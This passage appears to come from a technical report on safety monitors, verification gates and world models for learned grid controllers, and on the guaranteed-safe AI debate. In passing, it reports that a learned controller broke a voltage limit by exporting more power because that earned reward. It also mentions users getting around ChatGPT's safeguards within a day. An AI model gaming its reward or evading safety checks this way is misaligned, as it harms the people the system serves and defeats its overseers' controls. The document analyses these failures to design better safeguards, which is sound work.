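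A simplex decision module checks the controller's actions but usually assumes that the model of the grid is correct. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) also checks the model. It starts from a model already proved safe and derives from it, with a machine-checked proof, the conditions that measurements must meet for the safety result to apply.

Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The level is $x$ and the maximum $m$. A controller measures the level at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds and sets the flow $f$, which is positive when water enters and can't exceed one litre per second in either direction. In the model, the level changes at exactly the rate $f$. The controller is safe if it always chooses

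$$f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon},$$

because the level can then rise by at most $m - x$ before the next measurement.

The simplest monitor would check that $x$ is between 0 and $m$, but by the time that check fails, the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex instead produces a formula that relates each measurement to the previous one. If $x$ is the old level, $x^+$ the new one, $f^+$ the chosen flow and $t^+$ the time between measurements, the main conditions are

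$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+ t^+, \qquad 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon.$$

If every pair of successive measurements meets these conditions, the model could have produced the whole series. The proof covers everything the model can produce, so the tank has been safe at every measurement. This checks the coverage premise only for the history that is actually happening, which is far easier than establishing it for every history the real system could go through.

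ModelPlex derives three monitors.

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | Start of each control cycle | Whether the last two measurements fit the model |
| Controller monitor | After the controller chooses, before the valves move | Whether the proof allows the chosen flow |
| Prediction monitor | After the controller chooses, before the valves move | Whether the tank stays safe until the next cycle if the real flow differs from the model by up to a stated amount |

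In a simulation with a measurement every two seconds, the controller chose an unsafe inflow at 4 seconds, and the controller monitor replaced it with a command to drain the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, slightly more water flowed in than the controller had ordered. The controller monitor couldn't detect this because the order itself was safe. The model monitor caught it at 14 seconds, and the fail-safe action kept the level below the maximum.

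Real measurements would never satisfy $x^+ = x + f^+t^+$ exactly, so the model has to include the expected errors. If the level reading $x_s$ can be off by $u$, the real flow can be $d$ times the ordered flow and the clock can run slow by a fraction $c$, the safe inflow becomes

$$f \le \frac{(m - x_s - u)(1-c)}{d\,\varepsilon}.$$

With a maximum of 1, a reading of 0.6 and two seconds between measurements, the inflow limit under the ideal model is 0.2. With $u = 0.05$, $d = 1.1$ and $c = 0.02$, the limit drops to about 0.16. Uncertainty reduces usable capacity here, as it did for voltage margins. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors don't measure the whole state, which is normal in a distribution grid.

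Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for existing models of cars, trains and a robot, but they ran only the simulated tank with its monitors in place. Their results show that engineers can derive such monitors automatically, but don't show how well the monitors would work on a power grid.

### Warnings that come too late

A model monitor compares measurements, so it can only detect a deviation that has already happened. The simulated tank stayed safe because the extra inflow was small. In the voltage example, suppose the real voltage can rise by 0.008 pu a second, twice the modelled rate. It may be just under 1.038 at one check and 1.046 at the next. The module then switches to the backup, but the voltage rises for two more seconds while the backup takes effect, and it peaks at 1.062.

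Grid failures can happen faster than that. The South Australian wind farms cut their output in less than seven seconds. A monitor that relied on a snapshot every five minutes, as the learned controllers in Chinese control centres do, would probably have missed the whole event. In Spain, fast detection would not have been enough, because operators had to connect the shunt reactors by hand.

To avoid late warnings, Mitsch and Platzer use a prediction monitor, which acts before a deviation from the model can do harm. It works only if someone can state how far the real system may depart from the model between measurements. Mitsch and Platzer write that no guarantee is possible if this deviation could be unlimited. Runtime monitoring therefore still requires a bound on model error, although it can show that a bound was too small.

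*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of robots that keep learning during operation, discusses a method that calibrates a learned alarm on successful runs. The calibration limits how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that the alarm will detect a failure or that the intervention will be safe.

A monitor that reacts early enough may intervene so often that the learned controller is hardly worth having. *Learning When to Act* (2026) measured how often a safety override intervened on simulated machines whose mass differed from the mass in the model. A pendulum with 0.7 times the expected mass swung faster than the model predicted, and the override took over on about 30% of steps, though the figure varied widely between runs. A quadrotor with similar errors needed the override on at most 0.2% of steps because its safety margin was 9 degrees, compared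 with 1.9 for the pendulum.

### When the backup depends on the same model

Switching to a backup helps only if the backup works when the model is wrong. In Damare and colleagues' design, the barrier function, the switching rule and the proof that the backup is safe all come from one set of equations. If those equations are wrong, the decision module may switch too late, and to a backup that is less safe than the proof implies. Some designs need no proven backup and instead return to the last trajectory that a computer found safe, but that finding also depends on the model.

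ModelPlex has a similar problem. Its fail-safe action comes from the verified model, but the model monitor triggers that action when measurements don't match the model. The proof for the fail-safe action then applies only if the deviation is within the assumed bound.

A good backup depends less on the model than the controller it replaces. If the solar feeder's backup cuts the export to 0.5, the voltage stays within the limit for any resistance up to 0.1025, more than two and a half times the recorded value. If the backup stops the export altogether, the voltage stays within the limit whatever the resistance is.

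Even this simple backup relies on assumptions. Cutting solar output lowers the voltage on this feeder, but it raised the voltage in Spain shortly before the blackout, so a backup that always reduced output would have made things worse there.

Years of use can provide evidence for a backup controller that a model can't. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's secondary flight controller uses control laws from the older 747. Airlines had flown with those laws for over 25 years, so the evidence for them didn't come from the new aircraft's software or design calculations. The more sophisticated normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in states from which the secondary one could take over. No learned grid controller has a backup with such a record for every situation it might create, but conventional voltage and frequency controls have been used for decades in ordinary conditions.

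### Errors that only an action reveals

A monitor can't detect an error that has no effect on the readings. In the small feeder with the wrong switch record, the recorded and true topologies differ in which voltage the inverter at bus 3 affects. As long as that inverter's output stays constant, both predict the same voltages, apart from changes in load. The difference shows up only when the inverter changes its output, and a controller that narrows a set of possible topologies uses those same changes to rule some out. The hidden setting in South Australia's wind turbines was harder to detect, because years of normal readings would not have revealed it.

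Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any gate can do in this position. Suppose an action is safe if the grid is in state A and unsafe if it is in state B. Let δ be the distance between the readings the gate would get in the two states, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. If the gate approves the action in state A with probability at least $1-\beta$, then it must approve it in state B with probability at least $1-\beta-\delta$, because the readings differ by no more than δ. So if $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance of approving an unsafe action,

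$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

When the readings are identical, a gate that approves the unsafe action at most 5% of the time can approve the safe one at most 5% of the time. No algorithm can improve on this without a new kind of reading or a small trial action that makes the two states respond differently. If a trial raises δ to 0.9, the inequality no longer rules out a gate that approves the unsafe action only 5% of the time and rejects the safe one only 5% of the time.

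### A controller and a gate with the same wrong records

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (November 2026), Xia tested both remedies on a simulated 123-bus feeder with 26 solar installations. Xia used one model of the feeder to stand in for the real grid and determine whether each action was truly safe. The controller and the gate both relied on a second model, the operator's copy, which was built from the utility's records. This was not a matched-model test, because safety was judged with a different model from the one the controller and the gate used.

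Each of the 1,654 cases was a request to let two to five solar installations export more power, with an upper voltage limit of 1.05 pu. The ordinary gate estimates the present voltages, runs statistical tests for bad data and predicts the new voltages with the full AC equations. It approves the request if none is above the limit. Xia's improved gate does two more things once the ordinary gate has approved:

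1. It reads customers' smart meters at the four points where it predicts the largest voltage rises. If $y_j$ is a reading and $\Delta\hat v_j$ the predicted rise there, it requires $y_j + \Delta\hat v_j \le 1.05$.
2. It carries out a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compares the change at each meter with the predicted change. A constant error in a meter cancels out, because it affects the readings before and after equally.

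If either check fails, the gate rejects the request and refers it to a human operator. With the meter check, the estimate of the present voltage no longer matters at those four points, so the true voltage there can exceed the limit by at most the meter's error plus the error in the predicted rise.

Xia then put one kind of error at a time into the operator's copy. The table shows the share of truly unsafe requests that each gate approved, along with the results of using a lower voltage limit in the ordinary gate.

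| Error in the operator's records | Ordinary gate | With meters and trial | With 0.5% margin | With 1% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solar installation listed on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% | 13% | 0% |
| Impedance of a side line 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| An inverter's automatic voltage control switched off | 12% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| A transformer tap reported one step too low | 14% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
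| A section of line switched to another connection | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *Safe requests rejected when the records are right* | 3% | 22% | 51% | 100% |

Xia deliberately placed every request near the limit, so these percentages don't show how often a gate would fail in the field. The highest voltage was between 1.04 and 1.0495 pu after a safe request, and between 1.0505 and 1.065 pu after an unsafe one. Most requests on a real feeder would be easier to judge, but a learned controller that earns more by exporting more would tend to make requests close to the limit.

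Wrong phase labels were the most harmful errors. A distribution line normally has three phases, each with its own voltage, and a small solar installation connects to only one of them. If the records name the wrong phase, the gate predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. Smart meters help less here because the list that matches meters to phases comes from the same records. The meter check alone reduced wrong approvals from 42% to 28%, the trial alone to 21%, and the two together to 12%. Many of the remaining errors got through because the trial was small. Most followed a trial of only a quarter of the request, where the unexpected voltage change was typically less than twice the measurement noise.

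With a wrong impedance in the model, the trial alone reduced wrong approvals only from 24% to 23%. The error affected only one side line, and a partial export probably changed the voltages too little for the meters to reveal the error. The meter check reduced wrong approvals to 12%, although it still used the predicted voltage rise, which the wrong impedance had distorted.

### Caught errors and rejected requests

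When the switch record was wrong, the ordinary gate approved no requests, safe or unsafe. A wrong switch position contradicts so many measurements that the tests for bad data fail, and the gate approves nothing until someone corrects the record. The same kind of contradiction stopped MISO's state estimator in 2003. Without the tests, the gate would have approved 44% of the unsafe requests. Stopping is the right response to a plainly wrong model, but it leaves the operator without the controller, perhaps just after the network has changed, when there is most to do.

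A margin protected against every record error in the table, and a 1% margin did so completely. But margins also made the gate reject safe requests, because the safe requests in the test all ended between 1.04 and 1.0495 pu. With a 1% margin, the gate rejects anything predicted to exceed about 1.04 pu, so it rejected all of them. A 0.5% margin puts the limit at about 1.045 pu. Slightly under half of the range lies above that, and the gate rejected 51% of the safe requests.

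Against record errors alone, the 0.5% margin was about as safe as the meters and trial for phase labels, and safer for impedance. But the margin rejected 51% of safe requests, while the improved gate rejected only 22%. The margin treats every request as if the records were wrong, whereas the extra readings let the gate reject mainly the requests that the evidence suggests are unsafe. Part of the gate's protection must also come from ordinary strictness, since four noisy readings give it four chances to reject a request near the limit. The meter check rejected 56% of the safe requests that came within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away.

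Falsified telemetry misled the ordinary gate even more often than wrong records did, and independent readings prevented most of those approvals as well.

### What makes a second check worth having

The chance that two checks both miss a dangerous action is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses, given that the first missed}).$$

A second check adds assurance only to the extent that its evidence is independent of the first's. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions for unrelated reasons, 1% get past both. But if they miss for the same reason, such as a wrong line in a shared database, the second check misses every action the first missed and adds nothing.

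Xia's phase-label results roughly follow this arithmetic. Of the unsafe requests that the ordinary gate had approved, the meter check let through two thirds and the trial let through half. If the two checks were independent, a third would have passed both, reducing the ordinary gate's 42% to 14%. The actual figure was 12%. Both checks use the same meters, but they tend to miss different cases because the meter check tests the present voltage and the trial tests how the voltage responds.

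Whether a check is independent depends on the kind of error. When Xia replaced the smart meters with voltage readings from the solar installations themselves, the check worked almost as well against record errors. Wrong approvals rose from 28% to 29% for phase labels and from 12% to 14% for impedance. The ordinary gate already uses data that include these readings, but the readings are independent of errors in the impedance records. They don't protect against false readings from the same source.

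Requiring a model to use a check doesn't give the check any evidence it lacks. Xia let two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, decide on requests with the improved gate available as a tool. When the phase labels were wrong, Haiku's decisions led to a violation in 9 of 50 unsafe cases with the gate optional and in 11 of 50 with it compulsory. For Sonnet the figures were 10 and 13. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The models nearly always used the gate even when it was optional, and almost every violation came from an action that the gate had approved.

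Using separate teams or separate programs doesn't ensure independence either. Xia cites a classic experiment in which programs written by different people for the same task failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Mitigating potential deviations*, a University of York guide to machine learning in safety-critical systems, recommends diverse components but warns engineers not to assume that their failures are independent, and advises them to examine how failures correlate, using experimental data where they can.

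For a grid, an engineer can start by listing the meters and records that each check relies on. If an item is on every list, as the phase labels were in Xia's test, errors in it can get past every check. The trial helps because it adds the grid's own response to the list, but it has to be large enough to measure and small enough to be safe. In Xia's simulations, the trials never broke the voltage limit when the records were right, and did so in about one in a thousand cases when the phase labels were wrong. Reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, so these checks suit a planned increase in solar export better than a sudden disturbance. Xia tested them on only one feeder, in steady state. Catching wrong phase labels still requires evidence from outside the records, and researchers are working on ways to infer each meter's phase from its voltage readings.

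## What guaranteed-safe AI asks of a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending the three-part argument that engineers use for a feeder or a water tank to AI systems that may act far outside any control room. Its 17 authors include the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The case for guaranteed-safe AI starts from the limits of testing, which can find unsafe behaviour but can't show that none is left. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper's example of a better approach is civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

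### The definition

A guaranteed safe AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three criteria:

1. The safety specification encodes the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a proof, a bound on the probability of failure or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification in the world model.
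3. The world model includes every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximates them.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only rules about a program's inputs and outputs, such as "never order an export above 1.28". To check a rule about an outcome, such as "never let the voltage exceed 1.05 pu", it needs a description of how the export affects the voltage. The description can be coarse, as long as it includes everything the specification refers to.

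An appendix gives the formal version. If $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, $A$ the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations, a world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)).$$

Here $\Delta(O \times S)$ is the set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. An ordinary probabilistic simulator returns one such distribution for each state and action, but $\mathcal P$ means that this model may return a set of them. The probabilities express uncertainty that can be quantified, which the paper calls Bayesian, while the set expresses uncertainty that can't, which economists call Knightian.

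The specification then assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of controller and world model. For a grid, this could be the probability that every voltage stays in its band for a year. The verifier computes or estimates the number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The grid examples in the table are not from their paper and fit its ranking only roughly.

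| Level | World model | Nearest grid example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data | A controller trained with penalties and no verifier |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A voltage predictor trained only on measurements |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made | None of the systems discussed here |
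| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Power-flow and dynamic models, at best |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | None; LinDistFlow comes close for high voltages |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds | Ladkin's specification that is always true |

Power-flow models reach Level 3 at most, because engineers can read every term in the equations but have rarely audited all the numbers. When Florida Power & Light inspected its equipment, one rating in twelve was wrong. Most grid models also return a single prediction, while the proposal requires probabilities or sets of possible outcomes. The shield that Malik tested, for example, predicts one loading per line for each action and leaves out disturbances.

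Dalrymple and colleagues give a higher rating, Level 4 or 5, to models that engineers write by hand, as for aircraft controllers. For grids, that seems too high by the paper's own definition. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physics, and no such proof can exist for the DC equations, since Baker showed that every DC dispatch is infeasible under the AC equations. LinDistFlow comes closer to meeting this requirement because it overestimates voltages, which gives a sound upper bound on them, provided the line data are right.

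That proviso would still apply at Level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics isn't enough, because safety also depends on initial conditions that someone has to infer from data. On a power grid, these include the resistance of every cable and the position of every switch.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* warns that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. This matters at Level 1, where it is tempting to trust a model because it predicts well. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) explains one reason, using programs that a language model writes to simulate games. Developers accept a program once it reproduces every move in a sample of random play. A competent planner then searches deep positions that random play seldom reaches, so a program that passes this test may be wrong about the positions the planner relies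 on it to simulate. The same thing happened on the solar feeder, where the model's "safe" verdicts were all correct until a controller began to export more power than anyone had before.

Few useful specifications meet Level 5, because they would have to hold in every possible world. The Lyapunov proof for the battery controller is a small step toward that level, because it holds for any positive inertia and damping, though only if the equations have the right form.

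The levels rank models by how well people can check them, not by how accurate they are. In 1996, western American utilities had a dynamic model that engineers had written and could inspect, but it showed a well-damped response to a disturbance that broke up the real grid. Dalrymple and colleagues expect designers to mix levels within one system, for example by using strict models for sensors and weaker ones for social behaviour.

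### Models that allow more than can happen

No grid model can predict when a customer will switch on a kettle or when a tree will fall on a line. The proposal's central technical idea is that a model only needs to list such events as possible. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and probably some things it can't, is called a sound over-approximation.

To state the condition exactly, let $x$ be the full state of the real system and $d(x)$ its description in the model, which might contain only the voltages. Let $f(x,u)$ be the set of states that could really follow after action $u$, and $g(d(x),u)$ the set of descriptions that the model allows next. The model is sound if, for every state and action,

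$$x' \in f(x,u) \;\Rightarrow\; d(x') \in g(d(x),u).$$

In words, the model's list includes whatever really happens next. Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general version that includes probabilities. In the notation used here, it is $f \circ d \preceq d \circ g$, with each composition read from left to right. This means that if you take a real step and then describe the result, the description stays within what the model allows when you describe the starting state first and then take a modelled step.

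This single-step condition also covers whole histories. If the model describes the starting state correctly, the real second state is on the model's list, as is the real third state, and so on. Every real history therefore has a counterpart in the model, which is the coverage premise that any safety proof needs.

Nondeterminism means listing possible outcomes without giving them probabilities. The verifier has to check every outcome on the list, including the unlikely ones. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it for human behaviour, where a model could specify a set of possible behaviours for each person. Grid operators have used something similar for decades in the N-1 rule, which they apply without predicting which line will fail or why.

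Nondeterminism also allows a weaker assumption in Rafy's safety proof for the TwinGridShield gate. The proof assumes that the gate predicts the next state exactly, which no real gate can do. Suppose the gate instead predicts a set of next states $\hat F(x_t,a_t)$ and releases a command only if the whole set lies inside the safe set $\mathcal S$. The proof then needs only the assumption that the real next state is in $\hat F(x_t,a_t)$. A real gate could meet this assumption if its error ranges were wide enough.

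### The solar feeder with a range of resistances

On the solar feeder, the formula $V^2 = 1 + 2rP$ led to a false certificate because the records listed the resistance $r$ as 0.04 when it was actually 0.064. Suppose the engineer is unsure of the resistance and instead enters a range from 0.03 to 0.064. The model then predicts a range of voltages for each export, and the verifier issues a certificate only if the whole range is at or below 1.05 pu.

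| Export, P (pu) | Lowest possible voltage | Highest possible voltage | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.015 | 1.032 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 1.024 | 1.050 | Yes, just |
| 1.00 | 1.030 | 1.062 | No |
| 1.28 | 1.038 | 1.079 | No |

The certificates are now correct, even though the model is much vaguer than before. It doesn't need to specify which resistance is likely. If the engineer had instead given the record a 99% chance of being right, a specification that tolerated a 1% risk would have allowed the export of 1.28.

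The model can treat customers in the same way, allowing their consumption to be anything from 0 to 0.5 without a forecast. The highest voltages occur when they use nothing, so the table still applies. The lowest occurs after dark, with no solar power and full consumption, when $V^2 = 1 - 2 \times 0.064 \times 0.5 = 0.936$ and the voltage is about 0.967 pu. The line losses that the formula ignores would lower this by only about 0.001. The certificate therefore covers both limits for any consumption in that range.

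Yeh and colleagues use a margin that does the same for a whole network. It keeps the voltages within their limits for every matrix close enough to the estimated one and every disturbance within its bound.

So a guarantee can hold without the exact numbers if somebody knows their range. But the range is a claim about the world that no proof can establish. If the feeder's cable is thinner still, with a resistance of 0.08, the certified export of 0.80 produces a voltage of 1.062 pu. In the 2022 simulations by Yeh and colleagues, their proof applied only if the estimate's error was less than 0.01% of the true matrix's size, which no utility could confirm from ordinary records.

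### The objection that the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) made this his main objection to the proposal in a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users. But he told supporters of the three-part scheme that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". They would still have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would prefer that they spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

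He is right that the problem moves. Brian Cantwell Smith made the same point about program proofs in 1985, and it also appears in more recent work on models written as computer code. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes how a verified program can serve as both the environment an agent acts in and the model it plans with, so that planning adds no prediction error. According to the paper, this moves the gap between model and reality without removing it, since any remaining error is in the specification or in how the agent perceives the world. The paper covers only domains that people can specify.

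Moving a problem can still be progress if it becomes easier to solve. On the feeder, the original question was whether a neural network would ever push the voltage too high. Nobody can answer that by inspecting the network. After the proof, the question is whether a cable's resistance is below 0.064, which a technician can measure. In South Australia, the corresponding question would have been whether the models of the wind turbines included every protection setting that mattered, and the operator had no good way to answer it.

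### Three replies

Nora Ammann, who co-authored the proposal and now directs a British research programme based on it, has replied to this objection with three arguments.

First, a sound model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be precise. A forecast that tomorrow's load will be between 20 and 60 MW is vague but probably right, so it can support a guarantee. A forecast of 41.3 MW can't, because it is almost certainly wrong. Likewise, in the grid results, the single resistance of 0.04 gave a false certificate, while the range gave true ones. Yeh and colleagues based their disturbance margin, which is also a range, on a single day of measurements.

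The second argument is that a runtime monitor gives further protection. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, Ammann describes monitoring as a way to detect observations that don't fit the model. Dalrymple and colleagues add a trustworthy backup controller and suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Shorter periods make the proof easier and limit how much the chance of a wrong model, compounded over $n$ steps as $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, can weaken the guarantee.

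A system with a safety guarantee still needs a monitor, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. The check is only partial, since some errors, like missing the hidden setting in South Australia's wind turbines, show up only when they do harm.

The third argument is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and guaranteed-safe AI makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues go further, arguing that if nobody can build a model good enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. That is plausible for guarantees, but Hatfield-Dodds's alternative doesn't offer one, and threat modelling can reduce a risk without bounding it.

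Writing an assumption down shows others what to test. Rafy stated that his gate needed exact prediction, and he went on to test this himself. Unstated assumptions are harder to catch. The western American model of 1996 left out automatic generation control without stating the assumption that it didn't matter, so a reviewer who checked every equation could have missed the error. According to Ammann's plan, as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the plan funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions.

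### When a sound model permits nothing

Critics reply that a model loose enough to be sound may be too loose to be useful. In the extreme case, a model that allows anything to happen next is sound, but no action can be proven safe under it.

The solar feeder shows how quickly the usefulness declines. The table gives the largest export the verifier can certify for different limits on how far the true resistance might exceed the recorded 0.04.

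| What the engineer can vouch for | Largest certified export (pu) |
|---|---|
| The record is exact | 1.28 |
| The true value is at most 1.6 times the record | 0.80 |
| At most 2.5 times | 0.51 |
| At most 5 times | 0.26 |
| Nothing | 0 |

Real records can be bad enough to make this a problem in practice. In Florida, no practical margin would have covered the worst errors in the line ratings, so the utility could not have built a model from those records that was both sound and useful. It solved this by inspecting the equipment, which is slow, expensive and separate from any proof.

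Missing mechanisms are harder to cover. A modeller who didn't know how wind turbines count voltage dips could still have allowed for the sudden loss of any nine power stations, and that model would have included what happened in South Australia. But on a grid with 1,000 lines and power stations, there are more than $10^{21}$ ways to lose nine of them, and hardly any grid could survive the worst. The N-1 rule is useful because it covers only one loss, but that also makes it unsound. A modeller who knew about the counting feature could have written a much tighter model, in which the wind farms cut their output only after repeated dips. A model may need only accuracy to be sound, but it must also be fairly precise to let a controller do anything useful.

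The improved gate that Xia tested falls between the extremes. If meter $j$ reads too high by $e_j$ (or too low, if $e_j$ is negative) and the predicted voltage change there is wrong by at most $\eta_j$, the voltage after an approved action is at most $1.05 - e_j + \eta_j$. The measured standard deviation was 0.0008 pu for the prediction error when the records were right, and about 0.3% for the meter error. If each error stays within three standard deviations, the voltage could still reach about 1.062 pu.

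To guarantee 1.05 pu, the gate would have to lower its limit by about 0.012 pu. That would probably have blocked most of the safe requests in Xia's test, since all of them ended above 1.04 pu. On an ordinary day, most requests would be further from the limit, so a gate with the full guarantee might work well enough. But a controller that earns more by exporting more would constantly hit the lowered limit.

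Better knowledge narrows the range, and some researchers want AI systems to acquire that knowledge themselves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that refine a predictive model as they act. The agents would also derive a simpler model that a verifier can analyse, and the error between the two models would be measurable. This would help most where conditions repeat, because a new controller may drive the system toward states where nobody has measured the error.

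### The programme that is trying to build it

The largest test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under the original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), teams of people would audit the mathematical models, which would serve as the "root of trust" for certification. Balancing electricity grids was one of the plan's candidate demonstrations. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, researchers in the theory strand are developing languages for modelling and soundly over-approximating a wide range of applications.

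ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme has since dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems, because general ones were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann plans to move the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and verification, and to make cybersecurity the first application.

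Dalrymple said he favoured software because it gives faster feedback and because less time is left before AI changes society. Software is also less exposed to the objection about world models, since engineers know far more about the chip a program runs on than about what is connected to a feeder. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

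Energy grids remain on the programme's list. One of its projects, *ARIA SAGEflex*, applies the gatekeeper idea to flexible equipment at the edge of the grid. According to its project page, system operators are reluctant to adopt controllers trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning because they lack safety guarantees. The project's first objective is a graded series of test problems.

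## Whether adequate world models exist for open-ended environments

Supporters and critics of guaranteed-safe AI agree that it won't produce a provably safe chatbot. Nora Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, because people understand them scientifically and chaotic dynamics don't dominate them. She doesn't expect it to work for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that whether advice harms someone can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, so a robust specification would need a very detailed world model.

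The argument is about everything between a grid and a chatbot, such as biology laboratories, road traffic, markets and computer networks under attack.

### What makes a grid easier to model

Several features of grids often let engineers quantify a grid model's error. The table compares these features with those of settings that involve people, markets, living things or adversaries.

| Feature | On a grid | In open-ended settings |
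|---|---|---|
| Known equations | Engineers can compare simplified equations with the full ones | No accepted equation gives tomorrow's share price or a person's response to an argument |
| A fixed list of components | The utility has a list of lines and power stations, though it may contain errors | New firms, mutated viruses and new software appear without notice |
| Measured states | Meters report voltages and flows | Nobody can meter a belief or a secret plan |
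| Agreed limits | Voltage bands and line ratings are numbers | People disagree about what counts as harm or misinformation |
| A fallback | Conventional controls can take over, and operators can disconnect customers | Nobody can recall a released virus or a published secret |

A setting can have some of these features and lack others. A stock exchange records every trade and can halt trading, but it has no equation for prices. Software follows exact rules, but an attacker chooses its inputs.

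An error bound must also cover errors that an adversary coordinates. In the earlier example of ten loads that each contribute a tenth of a line's flow, independent errors of up to 20% typically shifted the flow by about 3.7%, because they partly cancelled. An attacker who controlled all ten loads could push them in the same direction and shift the flow by the full 20%. An engineer who estimated the error from ordinary days would set the margin far too low.

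Grids don't fully have these features either. The South Australian operator had a list of wind farms but didn't know about the setting that made them cut their output. After the blackout, though, investigators could identify the missing setting and add it to the models. It is much less clear what to add to a model after a rumour causes a bank run.

### Dickson's case against strong guarantees

Andrew Dickson argued in detail against the approach in 2024. He mainly criticised a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who want DNA synthesisers and drones to be unable to operate without a proof of safety. He also criticised a paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. Omohundro, who co-wrote both papers, replied at length.

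Dickson starts from the premise that proofs apply to symbols, while AI systems act in the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

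Omohundro replied that engineers do far better than this for bridges. They have precise models and know where those models apply, and many of their bridges have stood for centuries. A program could check that an AI system's bridge design follows the same rules engineers use.

Another participant in the debate objected that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that satisfied every rule and still failed. This seems right, and the same kind of failure can happen without bad intentions. The learned controller on the solar feeder satisfied its rule but broke the voltage limit because exporting more power earned more reward. Omohundro agrees that present engineering practice wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of adversaries, so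 someone has to specify that class correctly.

He also argues from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system has must have a proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. If the axioms describe a bridge and leave out ships, a proof that the bridge stands does not show whether it would survive being hit by one.

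In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. One of Omohundro's critics asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep power. The proof is trivial in a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, but the calculation is impossible from basic physics. Omohundro answered that engineers can't prevent every physical failure but can bound its probability and limit the damage. That is a reasonable aim, and the bound has to come from records of how often generators fail.

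Dickson's next premise is that the most worrying AI threats are too complex to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, a modeller would need to know who might repeat it and where, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. A programmer in the same debate argued that engineers can prove a program resists certain attacks, because that depends mainly on the program. Proving that it will never damage anything else would require a model of everything it might touch, including undiscovered bugs in other people's database servers.

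Omohundro answers that developers carry the burden of proof, and that nobody should expose the public to a system whose safety they can't bound. By that standard, no company could release a general chatbot. The standard addresses what should be permitted, but it doesn't provide the missing world model.

The third premise is that, for most AI threats, nobody can collect enough data about the starting state. Dickson cites a Google project that spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes.

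Omohundro and Ammann both reply that a useful proof may need much less. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring, with the equation $m\ddot x = -kx$. Its energy,

$$E = \tfrac12 m\dot x^2 + \tfrac12 kx^2,$$

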